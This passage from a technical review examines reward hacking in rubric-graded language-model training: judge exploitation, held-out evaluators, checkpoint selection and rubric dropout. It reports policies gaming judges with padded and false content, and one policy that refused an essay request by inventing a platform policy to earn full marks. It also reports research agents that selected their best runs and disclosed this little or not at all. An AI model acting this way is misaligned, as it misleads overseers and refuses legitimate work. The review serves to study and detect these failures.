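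In the second invented plan, a knowledgeable reader can guess that the equal noise is meant to keep people from knowing about the filter. But under that plan, teachers might still insert the filters themselves. A judge that fills in the missing step gives the plan credit for the judge's own knowledge. In the third plan, class size is related, but adjusting for it doesn't account for infections that spread within a class.

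The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from limits of rubric grading in general. The mix could also be similar because the same model described every case, or because both judges worked with similar rubrics. The policy produced more of the answers that judges already tended to misgrade, so it didn't need to find an unusual trick.

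### When a better judge is not enough

To look for gaps in the rubrics, the researchers had the panel compare final answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the starting model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not.

For the rubric-free comparison, each of the panel's three models scored both answers from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and on overall quality. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the scores, so that the order would not favour either answer. Excluding ties, 432 prompts had a majority winner under both methods. On 304 of these (70%), the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. The same panel made both comparisons, so the reversal comes from what the researchers asked it to judge.

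| Dimension | Starting model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and predictably became more complete and less concise. The fall in factual correctness is more worrying. Overall quality fell much less on HealthBench, where the answers also grew less.

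A stronger training judge reduced the damage. Overall quality, as scored by GPT-5.4 without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons.

Judging without a rubric also favours some kinds of answer over others. The panel had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer without any. Two of the five dimensions, conciseness and relevance, mainly penalise unnecessary material. A reader who wanted as many leads as possible might have preferred the longer answers.

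*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) made a similar comparison with a different starting model, three training runs per subject and two other rubric-free judges. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the starting model in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, the figures were 1% and 90%. In writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. The reversal therefore has good support in medicine, but it depends heavily on the judge in science and doesn't appear in writing tasks.

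### Why faults are harder to list than omissions

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' content is the cause. They distinguish presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for including something, from absence-based criteria, which require it to be free of some fault. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics. Presence-based criteria had 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. About half of the total weight was on criteria that required a specific statement.

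During training, the weighted share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can add these disclaimers to almost any answer without any gain in medical knowledge.

Someone writing a rubric for the air-filter goal can read the published study and list what a plan should contain, such as a comparison group and a source of absence records. They can't get a similar list of faults from the study, because its authors tried to avoid them. A bad plan might misstate how filters work, cite an earlier trial that never happened, or devote half its length to classroom lighting, and nobody can list every such fault in advance. A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" covers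 more of them, but the judge then has to check every sentence.

This rewards a policy for adding material. Suppose a plan gains five sentences of background. One meets a criterion worth 3 of the 15 points, and the other four are false. If no criterion covers false background, the score rises by 3 ÷ 15, or 0.20. Feasibility is also hard to break down into things to include, so a policy may gain little reward for keeping its plans practical.

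*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this incentive by editing the starting model's answers to 300 clinical cases and grading them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, high-risk test raised it by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning also moved the reward by about one point, so the effects of the needless test and the missing advice were too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording.

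A rubric can also reward a wrong answer. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a rubric for a question that could not be answered from the documents they were given. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents reported no trials of whether it prevents infection. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. The judge applied the rubric as written and gave 100 out of 100 to an answer with this figure and 36 to an honest answer that no probability could be derived.

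In the main test, eleven models each wrote rubrics for 150 such questions, and an attacking model that could read the rubrics tried to exploit them. It succeeded on 8% to 26% of the questions, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. The attacker wrote single answers and did no training, so these figures don't measure how often a policy trained against the rubrics would find the same weaknesses. The problem is still relevant to research, where the right conclusion is often that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

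### Correlation and cause

Mahmoud and colleagues support their explanation with correlations. Because hard questions tend to produce both lower scores and more errors, the researchers controlled for difficulty by comparing answers to the same question at different checkpoints. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (r = 0.53), to make more factual claims (0.44) and to make more false ones (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no relationship with the number of these criteria met (−0.01). False claims seem to have increased along with presence-based scores mainly because the answers made more claims overall.

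These figures can't show that the balance of criteria caused the decline, because length, scores and claims all changed over the same training run. The policy might have learned to write longer answers for another reason, such as a judge's bias toward length, and met more criteria as a result. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the reward and train again.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Eat Your Precision* with the same starting model and RubricHub's medical questions, using a different training judge but the same rubric-free instructions. After ordinary rubric training, the model won 3.1% of comparisons with the starting model. Giving more weight to the existing absence-based criteria raised this to 8.5%, but didn't help on HealthBench. With a reward that also counted how much of each answer was necessary and correct, the trained model won 68.0%.

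The balance of weights in the rubric is therefore only part of the explanation, because putting more weight on the few faults a rubric names doesn't address the ones it omits. The success of the new reward fits this account, but some of that success was to be expected, because the reward measured some of the same qualities that the rubric-free judges were told to look for.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead blames adding up points, which lets an answer make up for failing a crucial criterion by meeting easy ones. Its main measure was how well medical answers met physicians' criteria that were not used in training. This score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 after ordinary rubric training. When the researchers changed only how the rubric's criteria were combined, the score recovered to between 34.9 and 36.7. Making the answers 42% shorter brought it to just 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain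 the loss.

Changing how the criteria were combined recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss, so gaps in the rubrics could explain much of the rest. Both explanations can also be true at once. A fault the rubric doesn't list has no effect on the score, however the points are combined, and a listed fault lowers the score only a little if the policy can earn the points back on other criteria.

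### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Using three large models to check for exploitation at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore proposed the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the policy and the rubrics. It measures how much the policy's behaviour changes when it can see the rubric.

1. The policy writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its instructions.
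2. A program calculates how probable the policy finds those answers, token by token, with the rubric visible and again with the rubric removed.
3. The gap is the average log-probability per token without the rubric minus the average with it.

In an invented example, the averages are −0.80 without the rubric and −0.50 with it, so the gap is −0.30. If the average without the rubric later rises to −0.65 and the average with it stays the same, the gap shrinks to −0.15. The policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it would write with the rubric in view. A gap of zero would mean that seeing the rubric made no difference to these probabilities.

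This comparison is useful only if the answers written with the rubric are good, and they were, at least by the rubric's standard. In medicine with the weak judge, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's normal answers never scored above 0.38.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judges, the gap came closest to zero partway through training, always within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, and then levelled off or widened. The training judge's own reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it didn't show when the panel's reward had peaked. In medicine, the gap and the panel's reward gave the same stopping point for the 7-billion-parameter policy (step 250) and the 14-billion one (step 200). For the largest policy, the gap gave step 325 and the panel's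 reward gave step 400.

The benefit was modest in these runs. Choosing the checkpoint by the gap would have given a panel reward at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint's, while choosing it by the training judge's reward would have given one between 0.45% and 1.81% below. A developer would also have to train past the turning point to recognise it, then go back to an earlier checkpoint.

The gap also doesn't show what a rubric leaves out, because it measures progress towards answers written to satisfy that rubric. With the strong judge in medicine, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, so a developer relying on it would have seen no reason to stop, even though the panel, working without a rubric, judged that the answers had become worse.

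### How far to trust the panel

All of these exploitation rates are measured against the panel, which consists of language models. To test the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members' verdicts with about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts and a similar number by science experts. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "unmet" verdicts, on a scale of 0 to 100. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, roughly the agreement that earlier studies found between human experts.

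GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, which is no worse than the panel. Even the panel's unanimous verdicts scored only slightly higher, at 80.5 and 80.3. When the panel rejects a criterion that the strong judge credits, the strong judge may therefore be right, and some of its 15–28% exploitation rate may be due to the panel's mistakes. The weak judge scored only four to six points lower than the strong judge, at 76.3 and 74.5, yet its training runs went very differently. The experts graded answers by GPT-4 models under other rubrics, so the check doesn't show how accurate the panel is on answers from a policy trained to score well with a judge.

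Mahmoud and colleagues describe the exploitation rate as a lower bound because a case counts only if all three panel members reject the answer. This rule protects against one member being too strict, but not against all three rejecting the same valid answer. That could happen because they received identical instructions and may have learned from similar data. They could also all accept the same bad answer, which would make the rate too low.

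The choice of reference can change such rates greatly. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the attacker's answers and the judge's scores fixed, and changed only the model that decided whether each answer was dishonest. Claude Opus 5 found successful exploitation in 33% of cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 67% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 76%. The other two models also flagged every case that Claude Opus 5 did, so requiring all three to agree would also have given 33%.

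Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one policy for each combination of subject, judge and model size. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for chance differences between training runs. The larger policies make it less likely that chance variation in training explains the rise in medicine, but the rise from 63% to 75% in science comes from a single run.

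## What makes an evaluator separate from the training judge

A held-out evaluator can reveal reward hacking but doesn't prevent it. The policy never receives the evaluator's scores, so it still learns to exploit the training judge's errors. Because training doesn't reward the policy for exploiting the evaluator's errors, the evaluator can detect the hacking, but only to the extent that its errors differ from the training judge's.

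The earlier example with ten criteria shows how much overlap between an evaluator and the training judge is too much. During training, the policy learned a confident phrasing that made the judge credit 60% of unmet criteria instead of 10%. The judge's score rose from 5.5 to 7.2, although the answers now met three criteria instead of five. Suppose three evaluators grade the same answers, and the phrasing affects each one differently.

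| Evaluator's reaction to the phrasing | Unmet criteria credited afterwards | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Half as strong as the training judge's | 35% | 5.5 | 5.45 |
| As strong as the training judge's | 60% | 5.5 | 7.2 |

An evaluator that shares half of the judge's bias would score the answers almost the same as before, even though they lost two of their five genuine merits. An evaluator that shares all of the bias would score them higher.

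An evaluator can differ from the training judge in at least five ways.

| Separation | Failure it can expose | Failure it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Different weights | The policy exploits the quirks of one trained judge | Errors that both judges learned from the same data or teacher |
| Different model family | The judge favours writing like its own | Errors common to most language models |
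| Different information | The output misdescribes the work behind it | Flaws that the records don't show |
| Different criteria, or none | The rubric leaves out something important | Errors that the evaluator makes under any instructions |
| No part in choosing checkpoints, prompts or rubrics | The reported score is partly luck | Errors shared with the training judge |

### Different weights

Two judges with different weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can still make the same mistakes. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes such a case. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used these scores to train smaller judges built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The smaller judges then supplied the reward for three policies. The tasks were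 general instructions, not research.

Some of the small judges returned only a score. Others reasoned in writing first, and most of those had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
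|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.88 | Collapsed |
| The same, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 0.90 | Collapsed |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 0.86 | Collapsed |
| 4 billion, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 0.86 | Rose to a high level |
| 8 billion, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 0.89 | Rose to a high level |

Agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict the outcome. Two of the judges had an agreement of 0.86, but only the one that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning produced policies that the gold judge scored highly.

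By reading the outputs, the researchers found that imitation had not solved the problem, although the gold judge's scores suggested it had. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, a policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade it. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a policy that banned the request. The gold judge accepted the invented policy in its reasoning, found nothing adversarial, and gave the response 9 out of 9. The judge had already been instructed to look for adversarial content, and several rewrites of its instructions didn't help. The trained policy used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs that the researchers inspected.

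The small judges may have picked up the gold judge's blind spots by imitating it, so a policy that learned to fool them also fooled the gold judge. Or judges that reason well may reject the cruder tricks, leaving only those that also work on stronger judges. In either case, the gold judge was a poor check because the training judges had learned from its scores and reasoning.

The policy also fooled a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed rival. In creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, more than Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and slightly less than OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On difficult technical prompts, with a different rival, it scored only 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. Its answers listed extra requirements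 that the answers already met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own.

GPT-4.1 differed from the training judges in its weights, its instructions and the prompts it graded, but these differences weren't enough to stop the tricks from working. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share training data, so the result doesn't show that the tricks would have worked on another company's judge. The policies trained from the other two starting models did much worse on Arena-Hard.

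### A different model family

A judge from a different company than the policy is less likely to have the same training data, and it would not be grading the output of its own model family. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that language models can recognise their own writing and prefer it. This matters when the judge and the policy are related, as in Goel and colleagues' study of research planning, where the training judge was a copy of the policy. A judge with this preference would reward the policy for its own habits, and a second judge from the same family might approve of them too. Most of the evidence for this preference comes from judgments of short outputs, which is a different task from auditing a paper along with its files. *Beyond fabrication* also cites work by Song (2026), in which a reviewer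 using a different model could find errors that a same-model reviewer missed, although the reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence.

*Into the Unknown* offers a way to test for such favouritism in research grading, because its judge, GPT-6 Astra, is also the highest-scoring agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the 135 submissions, three or four from each agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They kept the official prompt, rubric and grading code.

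The new judge was more lenient on integrity, passing 12 of the 30 submissions while the official judge passed 6. Seven submissions passed only with the new judge and one passed only with the official one. On individual integrity criteria, the two agreed 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.38. Chance variation explains little of the disagreement, because each judge gave the same verdict on at least 93% of criteria when it graded a submission again.

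| Developer of the agent | Integrity criteria failed, GPT-6 Astra | Integrity criteria failed, Claude Opus 5.5 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (8 submissions) | 3.5% | 1.3% | −2.2 |
| Anthropic (13 submissions) | 16.7% | 8.1% | −8.6 |
| Developers of open-weight models (9 submissions) | 27.6% | 23.9% | −3.8 |

OpenAI's agents came first under both judges, so their lead in this sample did not depend on having an OpenAI model as the judge. There is only weak evidence that Claude Opus 5.5 favoured Anthropic's agents. Measured in points, it was most lenient towards them, but the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.26), and OpenAI's agents had only 3.5 points to gain. In relative terms, the failure rate fell by 63% for OpenAI's agents, 51% for Anthropic's and 14% for the open-weight ones, which is not the pattern a preference for its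 own family would produce.

The two judges also ran in different software with different restrictions on file access, so the judge model may not be the only cause of the disagreement. Nobody has checked which judge was right on the 438 verdicts where they differed. Pass rates doubled when the judge changed, so the order of the three groups is better supported than any pass rate.

### Different information

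A judge that reads only the paper has to rely on the paper's account of the work, even if its weights differ from the training judge's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared numbers in the papers from *Into the Unknown* with the agents' own files. Annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. Of the 53 reported results that lacked support, 47 were in the agent's files, but as the result of a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper reported a standard deviation as an error, and another gave a baseline method's result as the proposed method's.

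A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files accepts almost all of these mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote one that also looks at the context:

1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It measures how many words the entry's label and file name share with the sentence or table cell in which the number appears.
3. It repeats the search for ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the original only if its best match passes a threshold and beats the best match of all ten.

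In one paper, the program traced an entropy of 0.8749 to an entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487. In another, 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not certify the number. Annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certifications they checked. The program certifies only about a third of the numbers that people can trace, so a missing certification is no sign of dishonesty.

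The program checked 99 submissions and found a difference that the official judge's scores did not show. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had nearly equal integrity scores on these submissions (92.4 and 92.9), but the program certified 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's numbers and 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's. The official rubric has only two or three criteria per submission about tracing numbers, so the judge mainly checks headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 5.5 reports those correctly and is less careful with the rest. They call this a hypothesis because some of the uncertified numbers they read by hand were traceable.

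The program and a language model also make different mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as a verifier, judged each number using the paper's text and the three best-matching entries. The researchers compared the two on 129 results that they had not used for tuning, 35 of which had no proper source. The program wrongly accepted 6 of the 35 and the model 11. Both accepted only one of the same results, compared with about two if their mistakes were unrelated (6 × 11 ÷ 35 = 1.9) and six if they overlapped as much as possible. These counts are small, but they suggest that the errors had little in common, even though the program had selected the evidence that the model saw.

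Fixed rules can also cover part of a rubric. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) grades spreadsheets with a rubric of 129 criteria, most of which apply to any one task. An AI judge handles 109 of them and a program handles the other 20, including whether the final calculations are correct. An agent that gets those calculations wrong fails the task, whatever score the judge gives it. A program can check fewer criteria in research, but it can still check whether a script runs or a table matches its log.

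### Different criteria, or none

A judge that follows the air-filter rubric won't mark a plan down for ignoring lingering colds, but an epidemiologist asked only whether to fund the plan might notice the problem at once. This is why Mahmoud and colleagues' three-model panel could prefer the trained model when grading with the rubric and the starting model when grading without it.

Removing the rubric makes a low score harder to interpret, because the evaluator may be applying different criteria. A reader who likes short answers would mark down a policy that had learned to be thorough, and this could look like reward hacking. It helps to change one thing at a time, as Mahmoud and colleagues did by keeping the same panel of judges when they removed the rubric. If they had also changed the judges, they could not have told which change was responsible. If the verdict reverses without the rubric,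 a developer still has to read some of the outputs to decide which verdict to believe.

### No part in choosing what it grades

A judge that isn't part of the training reward can still influence the result if developers use it to choose a checkpoint. They save many checkpoints during training and often keep the one that an outside judge scores highest. That judge's score for the chosen checkpoint will then be too high on average, because the checkpoint was chosen partly for a lucky score.

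Suppose every checkpoint has a true quality of 60 points, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best measured score then depends on how many checkpoints are compared.

| Checkpoints compared | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 62.3 |
| 20 | 63.7 |
| 100 | 65.0 |

None of the checkpoints has a true quality above 60. In practice, some checkpoints are better than others, so choosing by score helps. If true quality also varies between checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest scorer of 20 will have an expected score of 64.7 and an expected true quality of 61.7. On average, the developer will report a gain of 4.7 points when the true gain is 1.7.

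These figures assume independent errors. If all the checkpoints answer the same questions, an easy set raises every score equally and doesn't affect the choice of checkpoint, so the inflation is smaller.

Grading the chosen checkpoint again on new questions removes the luck in the selection, because the new grading errors don't depend on the choice, but it doesn't remove bias. If the evaluator gives long answers higher scores than they deserve, the developer will tend to pick the checkpoint that writes the longest ones, and the same evaluator will overrate its new answers too. Only an evaluator without that bias can reveal the problem. The same applies to choosing a prompt or a rubric. A team that tries 20 rubrics and keeps the one that gives the best final result with an outside judge has fitted its rubric to that judge, even though no training program used the judge's score.

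AI agents doing research also select results in this way. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 study by Owen at the research organisation Epoch AI, in which agents ran many almost identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that the study's rules did not allow.

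### Revising work for an AI reviewer

Work can become fitted to a judge even if no model's weights change. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises machine-learning papers. An agent receives a paper, its code and a review, then runs new experiments and rewrites the text. An AI reviewer reads the new version without seeing earlier drafts or scores. The agent then uses that review, which includes an overall score, to guide the next round. The system revised 30 papers submitted to ICLR, 25 of them rejected and 5 borderline acceptances, for five rounds each. In the main experiment, the original human reviews guided the first round and the AI reviewer guided the other four.

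The AI reviewer therefore both guided the agent, with its guidance taking the place of a reward, and produced the main score the researchers reported. Vats and colleagues recognised the problem and also had the versions from the main experiment scored by a second system, Stanford Reviewer, whose reviews the agent never saw. From the original papers to their best revisions, the average score from the reviewer in the loop rose by 1.16 points (5.37 to 6.53), and the average from Stanford Reviewer rose by 0.65 (5.50 to 6.15).

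Vats and colleagues conclude that the gains are real and not fitted to a single reviewer. The outside reviewer's scores support some real improvement, but they rose less than the scores from the reviewer in the loop. Part of that difference could come from fitting to the reviewer in the loop, though the two systems may also use the scale differently.

Both gains describe each paper's best revision, so selection inflates at least the first. Vats and colleagues give every score from the reviewer in the loop for ten randomly chosen papers. These papers averaged 5.3 at the start, 5.8 in the last round and 6.6 at their best, so reporting the last version would have cut the gain from 1.3 points to 0.5. Chance could produce a large gain even if the papers didn't improve. If a reviewer's scores for an unchanged paper had a standard deviation of one point, the best of five readings would average 1.16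 points above the paper's mean score.

The comparison with unguided revision is weaker evidence, because only the reviewer from the loop scored the unguided papers. The agent in that condition got the same general request for self-criticism every round, and its papers improved much less. But an agent that has read a reviewer's objections should be better at satisfying that reviewer, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage another reader would notice.

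One result does suggest that the reviewer was not easy to satisfy. The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself, such as lack of novelty. Vats and colleagues looked up the 23 earlier papers that the reviewer cited in its remaining objections to novelty and found that all of them existed and were relevant. However, the reviewer was instructed not to audit code, so it could not have detected a mismatch between a new experiment and its description.

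In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave the reviewer in the loop much more information. In five runs, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose a question, did the research and wrote a paper. Claude Opus 5.5 then reran each study from its records and reviewed the first draft. The agent revised the paper once and did not need the reviewer's approval. Afterwards, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder each reviewed the final papers twice, without access to code or records. The table shows average scores out of 5.

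| | Claude Opus 5.5 (in the loop, first drafts) | Gemini 4 Argon (outside, final papers) | Muse Wonder (outside, final papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Verifiability | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Novelty | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Generality | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Usefulness | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Clarity | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

All three reviewers found the papers fairly sound, but narrow and hard to read. The outside reviewers gave higher marks for correctness, perhaps because the revision had fixed mistakes or because they could not see the records. It is unclear which, since the model, the information and the draft all changed together. The agents accepted all 40 of the reviewer's findings, 11 only in part, but clarity scores were about as low after revision as before.

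The most serious finding concerned a draft that claimed satellite image data improved the matching of similar wetlands. The agent's planned control tests with scrambled data had produced changes just as large. The agent had also written a rule in advance for when it could claim an improvement, but the draft's abstract did not follow it. Because the plan was on record, Claude Opus 5.5 could check the draft against it, and the agent withdrew the claim. Fujimura also cites Luo and colleagues, who found that logs and code are far better than the finished paper for detecting problems such as data leakage and selective reporting.

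On a ten-point scale for a strong venue, the two outside reviewers gave the papers different average scores, 5.4 from Gemini 4 Argon and 4.1 from Muse Wonder. Gemini 4 Argon rated every paper good enough for a workshop, while Muse Wonder clearly did so in only 3 of its 10 reviews and recommended rejection in 2. Nobody has compared either reviewer's verdicts on these papers with human ones. Fujimura also disclosed two choices made after seeing results. One was to count a pilot run among the five, and the other was to treat reviews of the PDF files as the main result after an earlier set of reviews had used a different format.

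### Keeping the policy's reasoning away from the graders

Developers can withhold information from the training judge so that the information stays useful as evidence. Many policies write out their reasoning before they answer, and in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI discusses hiding this reasoning from graders during training. If graders could see it, the policy could earn reward for reasoning that looks careful and honest, whatever the policy went on to do. Hiding the reasoning removes this direct reward, so a monitor that reads it later has a better chance of learning how the policy reached its answer. For example, it would be a useful warning to developers if the policy wrote "the judge won't check the sample size."

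The separation is incomplete because GRPO usually gives the reasoning the same advantage as the answer that follows it. Training therefore still makes reasoning more likely when it comes before a high-scoring answer, though not because the reasoning itself pleased the graders.

### Whether to spend the best judge on training

A good reason to use the best available judge as the reward is that a better reward can prevent some of the damage that an evaluator can only detect after training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the policy trained with the strong judge got higher HealthBench scores than the one trained with the weak judge, and it kept them. In the study of reasoning judges, larger judges without reasoning delayed the collapse and allowed higher peaks. A developer who trains with a weak judge and saves the strong one for testing may get a worse model, even if the test measures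 it accurately.

A judge's score is weaker evidence of quality once a policy has trained to raise it. If the best judge supplies the reward, its score would rise whether the policy improved or hacked the reward, and any weaker judge that disagrees may be wrong. In the case of the refusals that earned 9 out of 9, the reward had come so close to the gold judge's verdicts that the gold judge could no longer reveal the problem. The researchers found it by reading the outputs.

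An evaluator has to be reliable where the training judge is weak, but it doesn't have to be better at everything. A program that traces numbers to files cannot tell whether an idea is original, but it isn't affected by praise or invented policies. A specialist may miss errors that a language model would catch but still notice that a plan makes no sense.

The amount of grading required is another reason to divide the work this way. The study of reasoning judges trained policies for up to 1,200 steps with at least 1,024 outputs per step, so the judge in the longest runs had to score more than 1.2 million outputs, while the test set had only 1,000 prompts. Specialists, or an agentic judge that takes half an hour per paper, could not grade that many training outputs, but they could grade a sample of the final model's work. A developer can therefore train with the strongest judge it can afford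 to run at that scale and reserve a slower evaluator with different information for the final model. The choice is harder when there is only one good judge and the developer cannot afford human graders or file checks. Training with that judge may produce a better model, but the developer would have little evidence of the improvement.

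## Making the training reward harder to exploit

If a held-out evaluator shows that a policy is hacking its reward, a developer can limit answer length, return to an earlier checkpoint, watch the self-internalisation gap or use a stronger judge, all without changing the rubric. Researchers have also tried to make the reward harder to exploit by changing which criteria count, how they are generated, or what information the judge receives when it applies them. Most of their tests use chat, medical or science questions. Of the systems below, only DR Tulu and DeepRubric have results on research reports.

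### Dropping criteria at random

With a fixed rubric, a trick that works once keeps working. If the judge accepts "calculations confirm that twenty schools are sufficient" as an estimate, the sentence earns three points at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make such tricks less dependable by ignoring a random part of the rubric:

1. For each question, the training program picks a random share of the criteria to leave out, such as 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three.
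2. It scores every answer to that question on the remaining criteria.
3. At the next step, it makes a new random choice.

The judge still grades all the criteria in one call, so the method adds no grading cost. Evaluations always use the full rubric.

All the answers to a question must be scored on the same selection of criteria because GRPO compares their scores. Suppose the policy wrote the air-filter plan twice, word for word. If one copy were scored on the criteria for the comparison, the use of chance and the absence records, it would get 12 out of 12, or 1.00. If the other were scored on those for the absence records, the number of schools and the budget, it would get (3 + 0 − 2) ÷ 6, or 0.17. Training would then favour the first copy, even though the plans are identical.

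Dropout doesn't change what the reward favours on average. It adds noise, and the amount depends on how an answer earned its lead over the rest of its group. If the program drops each criterion with probability f, the variance in an answer's lead is

f(1 − f) × Σ (wₖδₖ)²

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and δₖ is the difference between the answer's verdict on it and the group's average verdict. Suppose two plans each lead by six points, one because of a single criterion and the other by one point on each of six criteria. With f at 0.5, both leads average three points. The first has a standard deviation of 3 points and the second only 1.2, so training gets a much less reliable signal from the plan that depends on one criterion.

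Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. It also suggests that dropout would do little against a boastful phrase that makes the judge lenient on every criterion, because the resulting lead would be spread across the whole rubric.

To test the method, they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each model's answers to questions from two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table gives the largest model's average scores over steps 400 to 600, after the held-out judge's scores had peaked. The training judge's scores are calculated from the reported gaps between the two judges.

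| Criteria dropped | Medicine, training judge | Medicine, held-out judge | Science, training judge | Science, held-out judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 28.2 | 87.6 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 67.9 | 29.2 | 86.7 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 68.5 | 30.1 | 86.9 | 57.4 |

The held-out judge's scores showed a clear benefit from dropout in science and a small one in medicine, but the training judge's scores alone would have given a developer no reason to use it. Dropout mostly slowed the decline in held-out scores rather than preventing it. In science, the score fell from its peak by 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%.

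The gains in medicine may be due to chance. Nearly every setting had only one training run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model twice with 50% dropout. One run averaged 26.2, three points above the run without dropout, and the other averaged 23.1, about the same as without it. The largest model's scores in medicine were also uneven across dropout rates, at 29.2 with 30% dropout, 28.5 with 40%, 30.1 with 50% and 27.7 with 60%. The evidence in science is stronger because dropout helped at all three model sizes, by 2.1 to 7.0 points.

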